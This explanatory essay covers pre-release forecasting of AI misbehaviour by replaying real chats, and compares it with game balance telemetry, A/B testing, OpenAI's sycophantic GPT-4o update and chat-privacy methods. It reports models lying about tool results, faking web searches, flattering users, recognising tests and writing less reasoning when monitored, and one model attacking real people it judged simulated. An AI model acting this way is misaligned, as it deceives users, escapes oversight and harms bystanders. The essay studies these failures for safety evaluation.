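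The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held between August 2025 and March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These versions write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they reply. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business accounts, use through other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mainly describe consumer chat.

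The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background when nothing is happening. GPT-5 graded the replies, both in the simulation and after release. If GPT-5 missed half of the invented facts both times, the forecast could match the rate measured after release exactly, even though the true rate was twice as high as both.

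The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content, which makes 27 comparisons over the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment Simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

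Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts produced none from any of the models, so they could not show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. Much of the simulation's lead therefore comes from one category in which the older test had stopped working. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

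A developer also needs to know how common a problem will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour appeared in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

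| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2.

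A much simpler forecast is that nothing will change. Deployment Simulation was closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For a forecast p and an observed share q, the score is

−[q·log p + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)]

where lower is better. Common behaviours affect the average most because q multiplies the first term. What the simulation gained on lying about tools it lost again on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. In the statistical test, p was 0.66, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. Twenty categories are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the study gives no reason to think the simulation is better overall.

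Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in eight of 11 categories. That comparison favours the simulation because it includes only cases where "no change" was certain to be badly wrong, and a developer can't identify those cases before release. In the other nine categories, the simulation beat the no-change forecast only three times. It seems most useful as a warning that a rate may be about to change, and the previous rate seems a sensible starting point otherwise.

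The researchers corrected two of their own mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. A typing error had put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other mistake had weakened the estimates of exact rates based on difficult prompts. After that correction, the simulation still beat those estimates in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed result.

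The automated audit has had only one known new misbehaviour to find, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, and it detected the behaviour. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so a rarer fault would be a harder test. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculate that they would probably have noticed any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 20 cases in their sample. This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times or more.

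### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

A replay differs from a real release in two ways. The messages come from people who were using the old model, and the new model runs in a test environment that may not work exactly like the product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. In that replay the conversations are the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the environment. The total error is then a product of two factors:

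observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ forecast)

Here "own replay" is the rate in GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' messages. The first factor measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of the changed conversations.

For calculator hacking, the total error is a factor of about 21 (35.2 ÷ 1.7). Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error left in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The two errors can also cancel, so a forecast can look accurate when one makes it three times too high and the other makes it three times too low.

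The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The mismatch probably affected calculator hacking more than most behaviours, because calculator hacking depends on how the model's browser is set up. Hateful replies don't involve the browser, and none of the GPT-5.4 forecasts for harmful content was off by more than a factor of about 3.5.

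Changes in the conversations mattered less, even though the researchers used messages from December and January to forecast behaviour in the second half of March. But the models were successive versions of one product, and it would be risky to expect the same result after a bigger change, such as a new kind of tool.

For the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions in those months, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Still, it suggests that developers should replay the newest conversations they have, much as a game studio has reason to prefer last week's telemetry to last year's.

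### Simulating the tools

An AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a request over the network. The results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation, which may have changed or disappeared by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model the real tools would also be dangerous, because it might delete data or leak a secret during the test.

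Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the new model under test, and another copy of GPT-5.4 made up the tools' responses. To make those responses realistic, the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

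- the original task record, so that an identical request could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers tested the simulator's realism by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asking it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, this judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences, though the researchers kept improving the judge's instructions along with the simulator's.

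It matters more whether the agent misbehaves as often as it would with real tools. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of its rates with real tools. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. An outside customer's agent might work with a payroll system or an email account that is harder to copy.

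### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot run the same test because only the developer has its users' recent conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to share them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

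Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That signal is fairly weak, but any signal is surprising given that the conversations are two to three years old, about two thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

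Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original chats couldn't have contained it. The forecasts were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all kinds of misalignment, so a few extreme cases may account for the larger figure. Either way, an outsider shouldn't rely on short chats from 2023 to forecast how an agent will behave.

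Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. The error rose much more for faults that depend on what the model knew. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

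Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 applying its own criteria for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for investigating serious misalignment, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as false statements. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may judge other OpenAI models too leniently. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

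### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Replays also look like ordinary use, unlike most tests of AI models. This matters because a model that can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would with customers, a problem that game QA doesn't have.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and judged whether it was a test or real use. Two monitors read the chain of thought, one looking for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment and the other for any reasoning about how someone might check or grade its work.

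| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
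| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a school mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Adding two more capability tests lowered the minimum first-column figure for traditional tests to 98.9%. These figures show only that the detector could spot a test when asked to look for one. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also mistook some real conversations for tests because the users were doing homework or trying out the model.

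A model can recognise a test without this affecting its result. The detector identified nearly every AIME question as a test, yet GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading while answering one, and suspecting a test probably wouldn't help it solve the problem. Awareness matters more in tests of honesty or obedience, because a model can pass them by behaving well only while it is being tested. These were also the tests in which the monitors most often judged that awareness had influenced the model's behaviour.

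The replays produced slightly less suspicion than real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that this was because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and replays without simulated tools have fewer of them. The experiment was also easy in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies don't sound like its own.

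Newer models can be far more suspicious that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, whether it then behaved differently, or how often it considers this with ordinary customers. It also can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests.

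The finding is one of several results on how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. One result bears directly on Deployment Simulation, whose graders rely on the chain of thought to recognise several kinds of dishonesty. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. If a model can do that much thinking without writing it down, a grader could miss the part that shows its intent.

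A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

Anthropic therefore looks at a model's internal activity as well as its writing. For Mythos 5.2, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that this still leaves out what matters most, which is how much the behaviour changed and whether it got better or worse. This seems right. A developer could give a model the same task with and without signs of a test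 and compare what it does. OpenAI did something similar when it told agents that a monitor was watching. According to 凤凰网, they then wrote down much less of their reasoning.

Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

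### What a replay leaves out

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply because the user's next recorded message was an answer to the old model. Game developers who replay recorded inputs face a similar problem. If an update to a game like Retro City Rampage moved a door, the recorded button presses would steer the character into a wall, and the rest of the recording would be useless. Tencent's replay tests of its game coach also regenerated only the final reply.

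Game studios can get around this with simulated players. The agents that Riot Games' researchers tested choose each move after seeing the result of the last one, so they can keep playing when the game changes. Chatbot developers can similarly have a model play the user and continue the conversation, but it may not write what a real person would. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This may be because their graders look for faults within a single reply, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

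Replaying conversations is less likely to reveal failures that develop gradually, because even in a long conversation the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model becomes more flattering as each of its replies builds on the one before, a replay would show only the first step. A similar build-up may have contributed to the Bing chatbot's behaviour in long sessions.

Recorded conversations also leave out new uses. They show what people asked the old model for, and some people had probably stopped asking for things it did badly. If the new model can do those things, they will start asking again.

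A replay can find only what its sample contains. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and reweighting the results. They expect even this to miss dangers from a new ability if no old message would lead a model to use it. OpenAI continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for such cases.

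## What usage data and A/B tests catch and miss

Once a new version is live, its operator can measure what people do with it instead of forecasting it. Game studios collect telemetry, check whether any figure has crossed a threshold, work out why, make a change, and measure again. This works well for problems that show up in the figures the studio has chosen to watch. But in April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with a fault that helped make its figures look good.

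### Riot's rules for League of Legends

In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character called a champion. Before the game, players choose their champions and ban others. The developer, Riot Games, updates the game 24 times a year, as Chocat reported in *Worlds patch is coming on October 8* (2025). Many updates make champions stronger or weaker. Riot thought inconsistent decisions frustrated players more than any single imbalance, so it published its criteria in */dev* (2019).

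The thresholds in the table come from EarlyGame's *LoL Dev Reveals Thought Process Behind Pro-Skewed Balance Changes* (2023), except for the 5% figure, which comes from an August 2020 post in Riot Games' */dev* series. "Presence" is the share of games in which somebody picks or bans the champion.

| Players | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Win rate above 54%, or 52.5% if players ban it five times as often as a typical champion | Win rate below 49% |
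| Skilled | Win rate above 53.5%, or 52% at five times the typical ban rate | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | Ban rate above 50%, or win rate above 54% (52.5% at five times the typical ban rate) | Presence below 7.5% |
| Professional | Presence of 95% in one patch or 85% in two in a row; 90% or 80% at major international events | Presence below 5% |

Riot weakens a champion that is too strong for any of four player groups and considers strengthening one that is too weak for all four. An average across all players could mislead designers. Suppose a difficult champion wins 47% of games among average players, who play 90% of all games, and 58% among skilled players, who play the rest. Its overall win rate is 48.1%, so it looks weak, but strengthening it would make it even more dominant in skilled play. Riot can't adjust the champion for just one group, because all players use the same version.

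Professionals play at most about 200 games on a patch, too few for reliable win rates. For a champion that appears in 100 games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A champion that teams ban in every game has no win rate. Riot therefore relies on presence, the share of games in which professionals pick or ban a champion. If they pick a champion in 38% of games and ban it in another 53%, its presence is 91%, which is enough for Riot to weaken it under its rules for major events but not under its regular-season rules. However, presence measures what professionals believe, and they may copy one another.

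When a measurement crosses a threshold, designers still have to work out what to change. In 2018, Riot made the champion Kha'Zix better at slowing enemies so that professionals would use him. The change made him too strong and encouraged a style of play that didn't suit the character.

According to a June 2020 post in Riot Games' */dev* series, Riot compares the change in win rate after each patch with its estimate and looks for changes that went too far, even if the champion is still within the limits. Riot makes some corrections quickly through hotfixes, such as one from 5 February that gave the champion Mel more health (Cabreros and House, *Patch 26.3 Notes*, 2026). In Wild Rift, the mobile version, Riot considers an emergency hotfix if a champion's win rate exceeds 56% across the board.

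The thresholds can also create a bias. When professional play stopped for the season after the 2019 World Championship, Riot stopped getting the data that usually led it to weaken champions. It then strengthened far more champions than it weakened. Riot responded with a rule that if more than half of its changes make champions stronger, it also considers weakening some of the top performers.

Riot Games reported that fewer champions crossed the thresholds in 2020 than in 2019. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of better balance, because Riot was adjusting champions to stay within those thresholds and had changed some of them. Win rates also didn't measure how players felt about constant changes. Riot's lead gameplay designer said in Sheep Esports' *Riot Phroxzon* (2026) that the number of changes in 2025 had felt like too much for players.

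### Who bears the cost of late patches

Teams play the whole World Championship on one patch, over about six weeks, so Riot has to finish balancing before it sees the results. In 2017, an item called Ardent Censer dominated the tournament even though Riot had slightly weakened it beforehand. In 2019, teams in every game picked or banned Pantheon, a redesigned champion that professionals had played for less than one patch. Riot now tries to avoid large changes late in the season and keeps new champions out of international events until the top four regions have allowed them in their playoffs.

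Late changes to individual champions still affect some teams more than others. Kwak (2026), in *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship*, studied the ten championships from 2016 to 2025. For each team, Kwak looked at its games in the previous 100 days and at the patches it had not yet played. An AI model scored each change to a champion from −3 for a large weakening to +3 for a large strengthening. A team's net exposure is the sum, over all champions, of

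share of the team's games with the champion × total score of the changes

If a team played one champion in 40% of its games and another in 20%, and late patches changed the first champion's score by −2 and the second's by +1, the team's net exposure is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6.

On average, late patches weakened champions that made up 33% of a team's earlier picks and strengthened champions that made up 8%. In a typical year, the share of weakened picks differed by 23 percentage points between the most and least affected teams. Riot weakened 52% of the champions in the top 10% by popularity, compared with 6% of those in the bottom 80%. This follows from its published criteria, but it disadvantages teams that have specialised in the most popular champions. Teams with many strengthened champions didn't always get to use them, because opponents banned those champions more often against them.

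The effect on winning is uncertain. In an evenly matched game, a team whose net exposure was one standard deviation higher than its opponent's was about 1.3 percentage points more likely to win, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +3.7. With 1,097 games, the analysis would usually detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more, or roughly 6.3 points over a best-of-five series. It could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter to a team.

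Individual championships provide mixed evidence. Among the quarterfinalists, the Korean team T1 benefited most from strengthened champions every year from 2022 to 2025 and won three of those four titles. But when Kwak counted all participating teams, six of the ten that benefited most went out before the quarterfinals. The study also omits changes to items, because independent coders often disagreed about whom those changes helped.

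Kwak argues that Riot should have to justify late changes even if nobody can prove that those changes decided a title. Football's lawmakers approved the 2025/26 rule changes in March, to take effect on the normal start date of 1 July, while Riot released its championship patches 5 to 21 days before play began. Kwak proposes an announced freeze, a statement of how each patch affects every team, independent review and a way to object. Nobody has tested these safeguards, and an early freeze could leave a serious imbalance in place.

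AI updates can also hurt some users more than others, although Kwak doesn't make this comparison. If a new model is better for most users, an average over all of them would hide any disruption to a business that has written hundreds of instructions around the old model's habits.

### Automatic alerts and reward limits

Balance problems can usually wait for the next patch, but errors that give players free gold need to be fixed sooner. An engineer who leads operation security at Tencent describes several expensive mistakes in Efficient Ops' *How Tencent Secures Game Operations*. In one, a shop accepted negative item quantities, so players could take as many items as they liked. In another, staff set the number of gift packs in a promotion to thousands instead of 100.

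Tencent first used alerts with fixed thresholds. Each service produced more than a thousand alerts a week, and the operators stopped trusting them. The company then built a system that learns how items normally flow through each part of a game and flags unusual cases. With further tuning and lists of approved exceptions, alerts fell to fewer than ten a week. The engineer reports a detection rate above 88%, but that figure can't include exploits nobody has discovered.

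Staff also need to investigate alerts quickly. *The Economy of World of Warcraft* (Routhier, 2020), a presentation by a Blizzard security engineer, reports that the game has more than 10 million transactions a day. A search of 13 billion raw records took about 18 minutes, while a similar search of 1.2 billion prepared summaries took less than two seconds. Blizzard's automated search for unusual item sales was still a proof of concept.

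Some studios automatically limit the harm from errors. NetEase LeiHuo Testing Center's *Implementing Test Right-Shift in Game Development* describes how testers at the Chinese company cap the number of items the game can give out. Exceeding a cap triggers a warning or blocks the reward. The testers also get alerts about abnormal damage and characters who stay invincible for too long, and they have commands ready to reverse mistaken rewards.

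The online role-playing game Guild Wars 2 began to limit the gold and experience that players could earn by rushing through dungeons (Guild Wars 2 Wiki, *Game updates/2012-09-17*, 2012). In Petitte's *ArenaNet explains purpose of Guild Wars 2's diminishing rewards system*, designer Jon Peters calls such limits a "safety net" for when staff aren't there to deal with an offender. In the earlier formula for the total gain from an exploit, v/h + k·v·R, a limit lowers v, the gain per player per day, so it reduces the total even before anyone knows the exploit exists. But Peters admitted that some limits were too harsh on legitimate players.

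Unusual data can also have an innocent explanation. In the role-playing game Last Epoch, one feature can legitimately create up to 12 copies of the same item, so honest sales may look like an exploit. According to Last Epoch's *RMT and Exploit Statement*, the developer learned of a real duplication exploit three days after its discovery and fixed it the day it found out. The developer later banned players for abusing a different bug after reviewing each account's gold, but kept the details of its method secret so that cheaters couldn't avoid detection.

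All of these systems depend on measuring the right thing. Netflix's network engineers normally track delays and lost data, which show how well the company delivers a stream. When Netflix began streaming games, those figures could look perfect even when the game was broken. *Using Statistical Techniques to Automatically Detect Game-Breaking Issues* (Neidel, 2025) describes how the engineers added statistical methods to find broken sessions and group similar error messages.

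### What game companies learn from A/B tests

If spending rises after an update, either the update or a holiday may have caused it. In an A/B test, both groups play over the same holiday, so a difference in spending larger than chance can explain probably comes from the version they received. Game companies use these tests for difficulty, rewards, prices and much else, according to *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025).

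Some outcomes are much easier to measure than others. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16·σ²/δ²

players, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. Suppose 40% of players return the next day, and a studio wants to detect a rise to 42%. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so each group needs 9,600 players. Now suppose 1% of players spend $100 and the rest spend nothing. To detect a rise in average spending from $1.00 to $1.05, which is also a 5% increase, each group needs about 634,000 players. A studio with a small audience therefore has good reason to measure return visits, even if it cares more about something else.

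Teams also often have little time to test. Runge notes that teams running weekly events have at most a week to measure each one, while a change to how players progress may affect whether they stay for months. Suppose players of version A play for an hour a day, and 1% quit each day. Version B adds a bonus that raises daily play by 5% but also raises the daily quit rate to 1.2%. B is ahead by about 4% in total hours after a week, but behind by 12.5% over the players' whole time with the game.

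Studios can run longer tests, and Runge cites one that lasted nine months. They can also use early behaviour to predict later behaviour, but the prediction may fail if a new feature changes the relationship between the two. Even total hours or spending can be a poor measure of what players value. Someone may log in every day to avoid losing a reward and wish they didn't have to. Riot uses surveys and players' discussions alongside its balance data to learn what makes a champion frustrating.

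In multiplayer games, the two test groups can also affect each other. If half the players get a stronger gun, they will win more often and may enjoy the game more. If everyone gets it, the average win rate returns to 50%, so the benefit is much smaller than it appeared in the test. A studio can avoid much of this problem by giving each version to a whole region or by switching everyone between versions at set times. Players may also object to unequal treatment, especially in prices or matchmaking.

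Most chatbot conversations don't affect other users directly, which makes A/B tests simpler for chatbots than for multiplayer games, but choosing what to measure is just as hard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o through evaluations and with staff and users, then withdrew it within days of release. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

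OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

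A small example shows how the weight of a signal can matter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

frank: 0.8·(1 − w) + 0.6·w

flattering: 0.6·(1 − w) + 0.9·w

The frank answer gets the higher reward when w is below 0.4. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although neither answer has changed. OpenAI believed that something similar had happened with its update, and that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

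The evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were, however, studying related problems. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' ratings and how they use the product. Because it had also trained the model on one of these signals, the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

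Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. A New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests that the company had a clearer warning. Three employees said the team responsible for the model's behaviour created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Four employees said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

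OpenAI had to choose between the figures and its testers' impressions. It chose the figures, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so OpenAI had little time to learn from early users before everyone else received the update. A day may be enough to notice crashes, but people need longer to notice that a chatbot agrees with everything they say. The company monitored feedback for two more days and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

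### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, better A/B tests, more attention to hands-on testing, fuller announcements of updates and an early "alpha" test for which some users could volunteer. Its first statement had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

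Outside experts doubted there was an easy fix. One, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought that targeted changes might help a little but that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a public account of the model's testing, includes a sycophancy evaluation. In early measurements of real use, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users. OpenAI also added a choice of personalities to ChatGPT that month. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models. Its later pre-release forecasts also cover replies that encourage delusions.

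Outsiders will find it harder to check whether testers' impressions now carry enough weight. If OpenAI stopped a launch because a model felt wrong, the public would probably never hear about it. The company still has a commercial reason to please users. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards but still treated returning users as a key measure of success, and later made ChatGPT warmer and more personal.

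Users' wishes make this difficult too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. The episode shows how much trouble it can cause to change a personality that users like, although the restored model wasn't the withdrawn April version, and people can have good reasons to prefer a warm model.

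### Faults that users like

Telemetry finds a fault more readily when users dislike it, because they complain, give a bad rating or leave. But players like some faults in games. In Path of Exile 2, players discovered an extremely profitable way to collect currency, and the studio quickly cut the rewards with a hotfix, according to Gfinity Esports' *Path of Exile 2 Players Found Another Fortune-Making Strategy* (2026). PC Gamer reported that players had also become rich from an earlier exploit.

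In a multiplayer game, a fault that benefits one player usually harms another. This may explain why faults that users like are harder to detect in chatbots than in games, though none of these sources makes the comparison.

| Fault | What the person who encounters it does | Who else is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Complains or stops using the product | The operator, through an automatic report |
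| Overpowered champion | Keeps choosing it | Opponents, who ban it |
| Duplicated gold | Keeps collecting it | Other players, who face higher prices |
| Flattering chatbot answer | Gives a good rating and returns | Often nobody |

Riot's use of ban rates relies on this conflict between players, because a champion's opponents will complain about its strength even if its users never do. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job has no opponent in the conversation. A spouse or colleague may see the consequences but can't give the chatbot's answer a thumbs-down.

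Using another AI model as the judge may not solve the problem if that model learned from people's preferences. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincing sycophantic answers over accurate ones. The judge needs a separate standard, such as whether the chatbot changed its advice when the user disagreed but gave no reason.

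Direct measurement can show which subjects cause the most trouble. A 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found unusually high rates of sycophantic behaviour in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%).

### Privacy and consent

Riot can count bans without learning anything personal about its players. But a person or program looking for chatbot flattery in conversations about relationships has to read what users wrote about their partners. Chat logs can also include medical details, confidential work and information about people who never agreed to use the chatbot.

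AI companies can reduce the need for people to read conversations. Anthropic described one method, called Clio, in December 2024:

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that might identify a person.

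Analysts see the summaries and can look for patterns across many accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, even though the individual conversations looked harmless. It also revealed false alarms, such as safety filters flagging Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. Anthropic has since used this kind of analysis for its Economic Index reports. OpenAI also had software classify messages for its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

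These methods make rare faults harder to find. If the minimum group size were 1,000 in a sample of a million conversations, a fault that appeared in fewer than 0.1% of them would never get its own summary. The models that remove private details can also make mistakes.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. For any possible result of an analysis, it requires

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

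and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means that the result depends less on any one person. Google researchers applied this approach to chatbot conversations in 2025, in a system called Urania. In the simplest case, an analyst adds random noise to a count, with an average size of 1/ε if each person can change the count by at most one. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10. This hardly affects a count of 10,000, but it could completely hide a fault that affected five people.

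Consent is a separate question, because people may object to how their conversations are used even if nobody can identify them. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train models on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. The switch on the consent screen was already on, so some people may have agreed without thinking about it. ChatGPT's consumer accounts also allow training unless the user turns it off.

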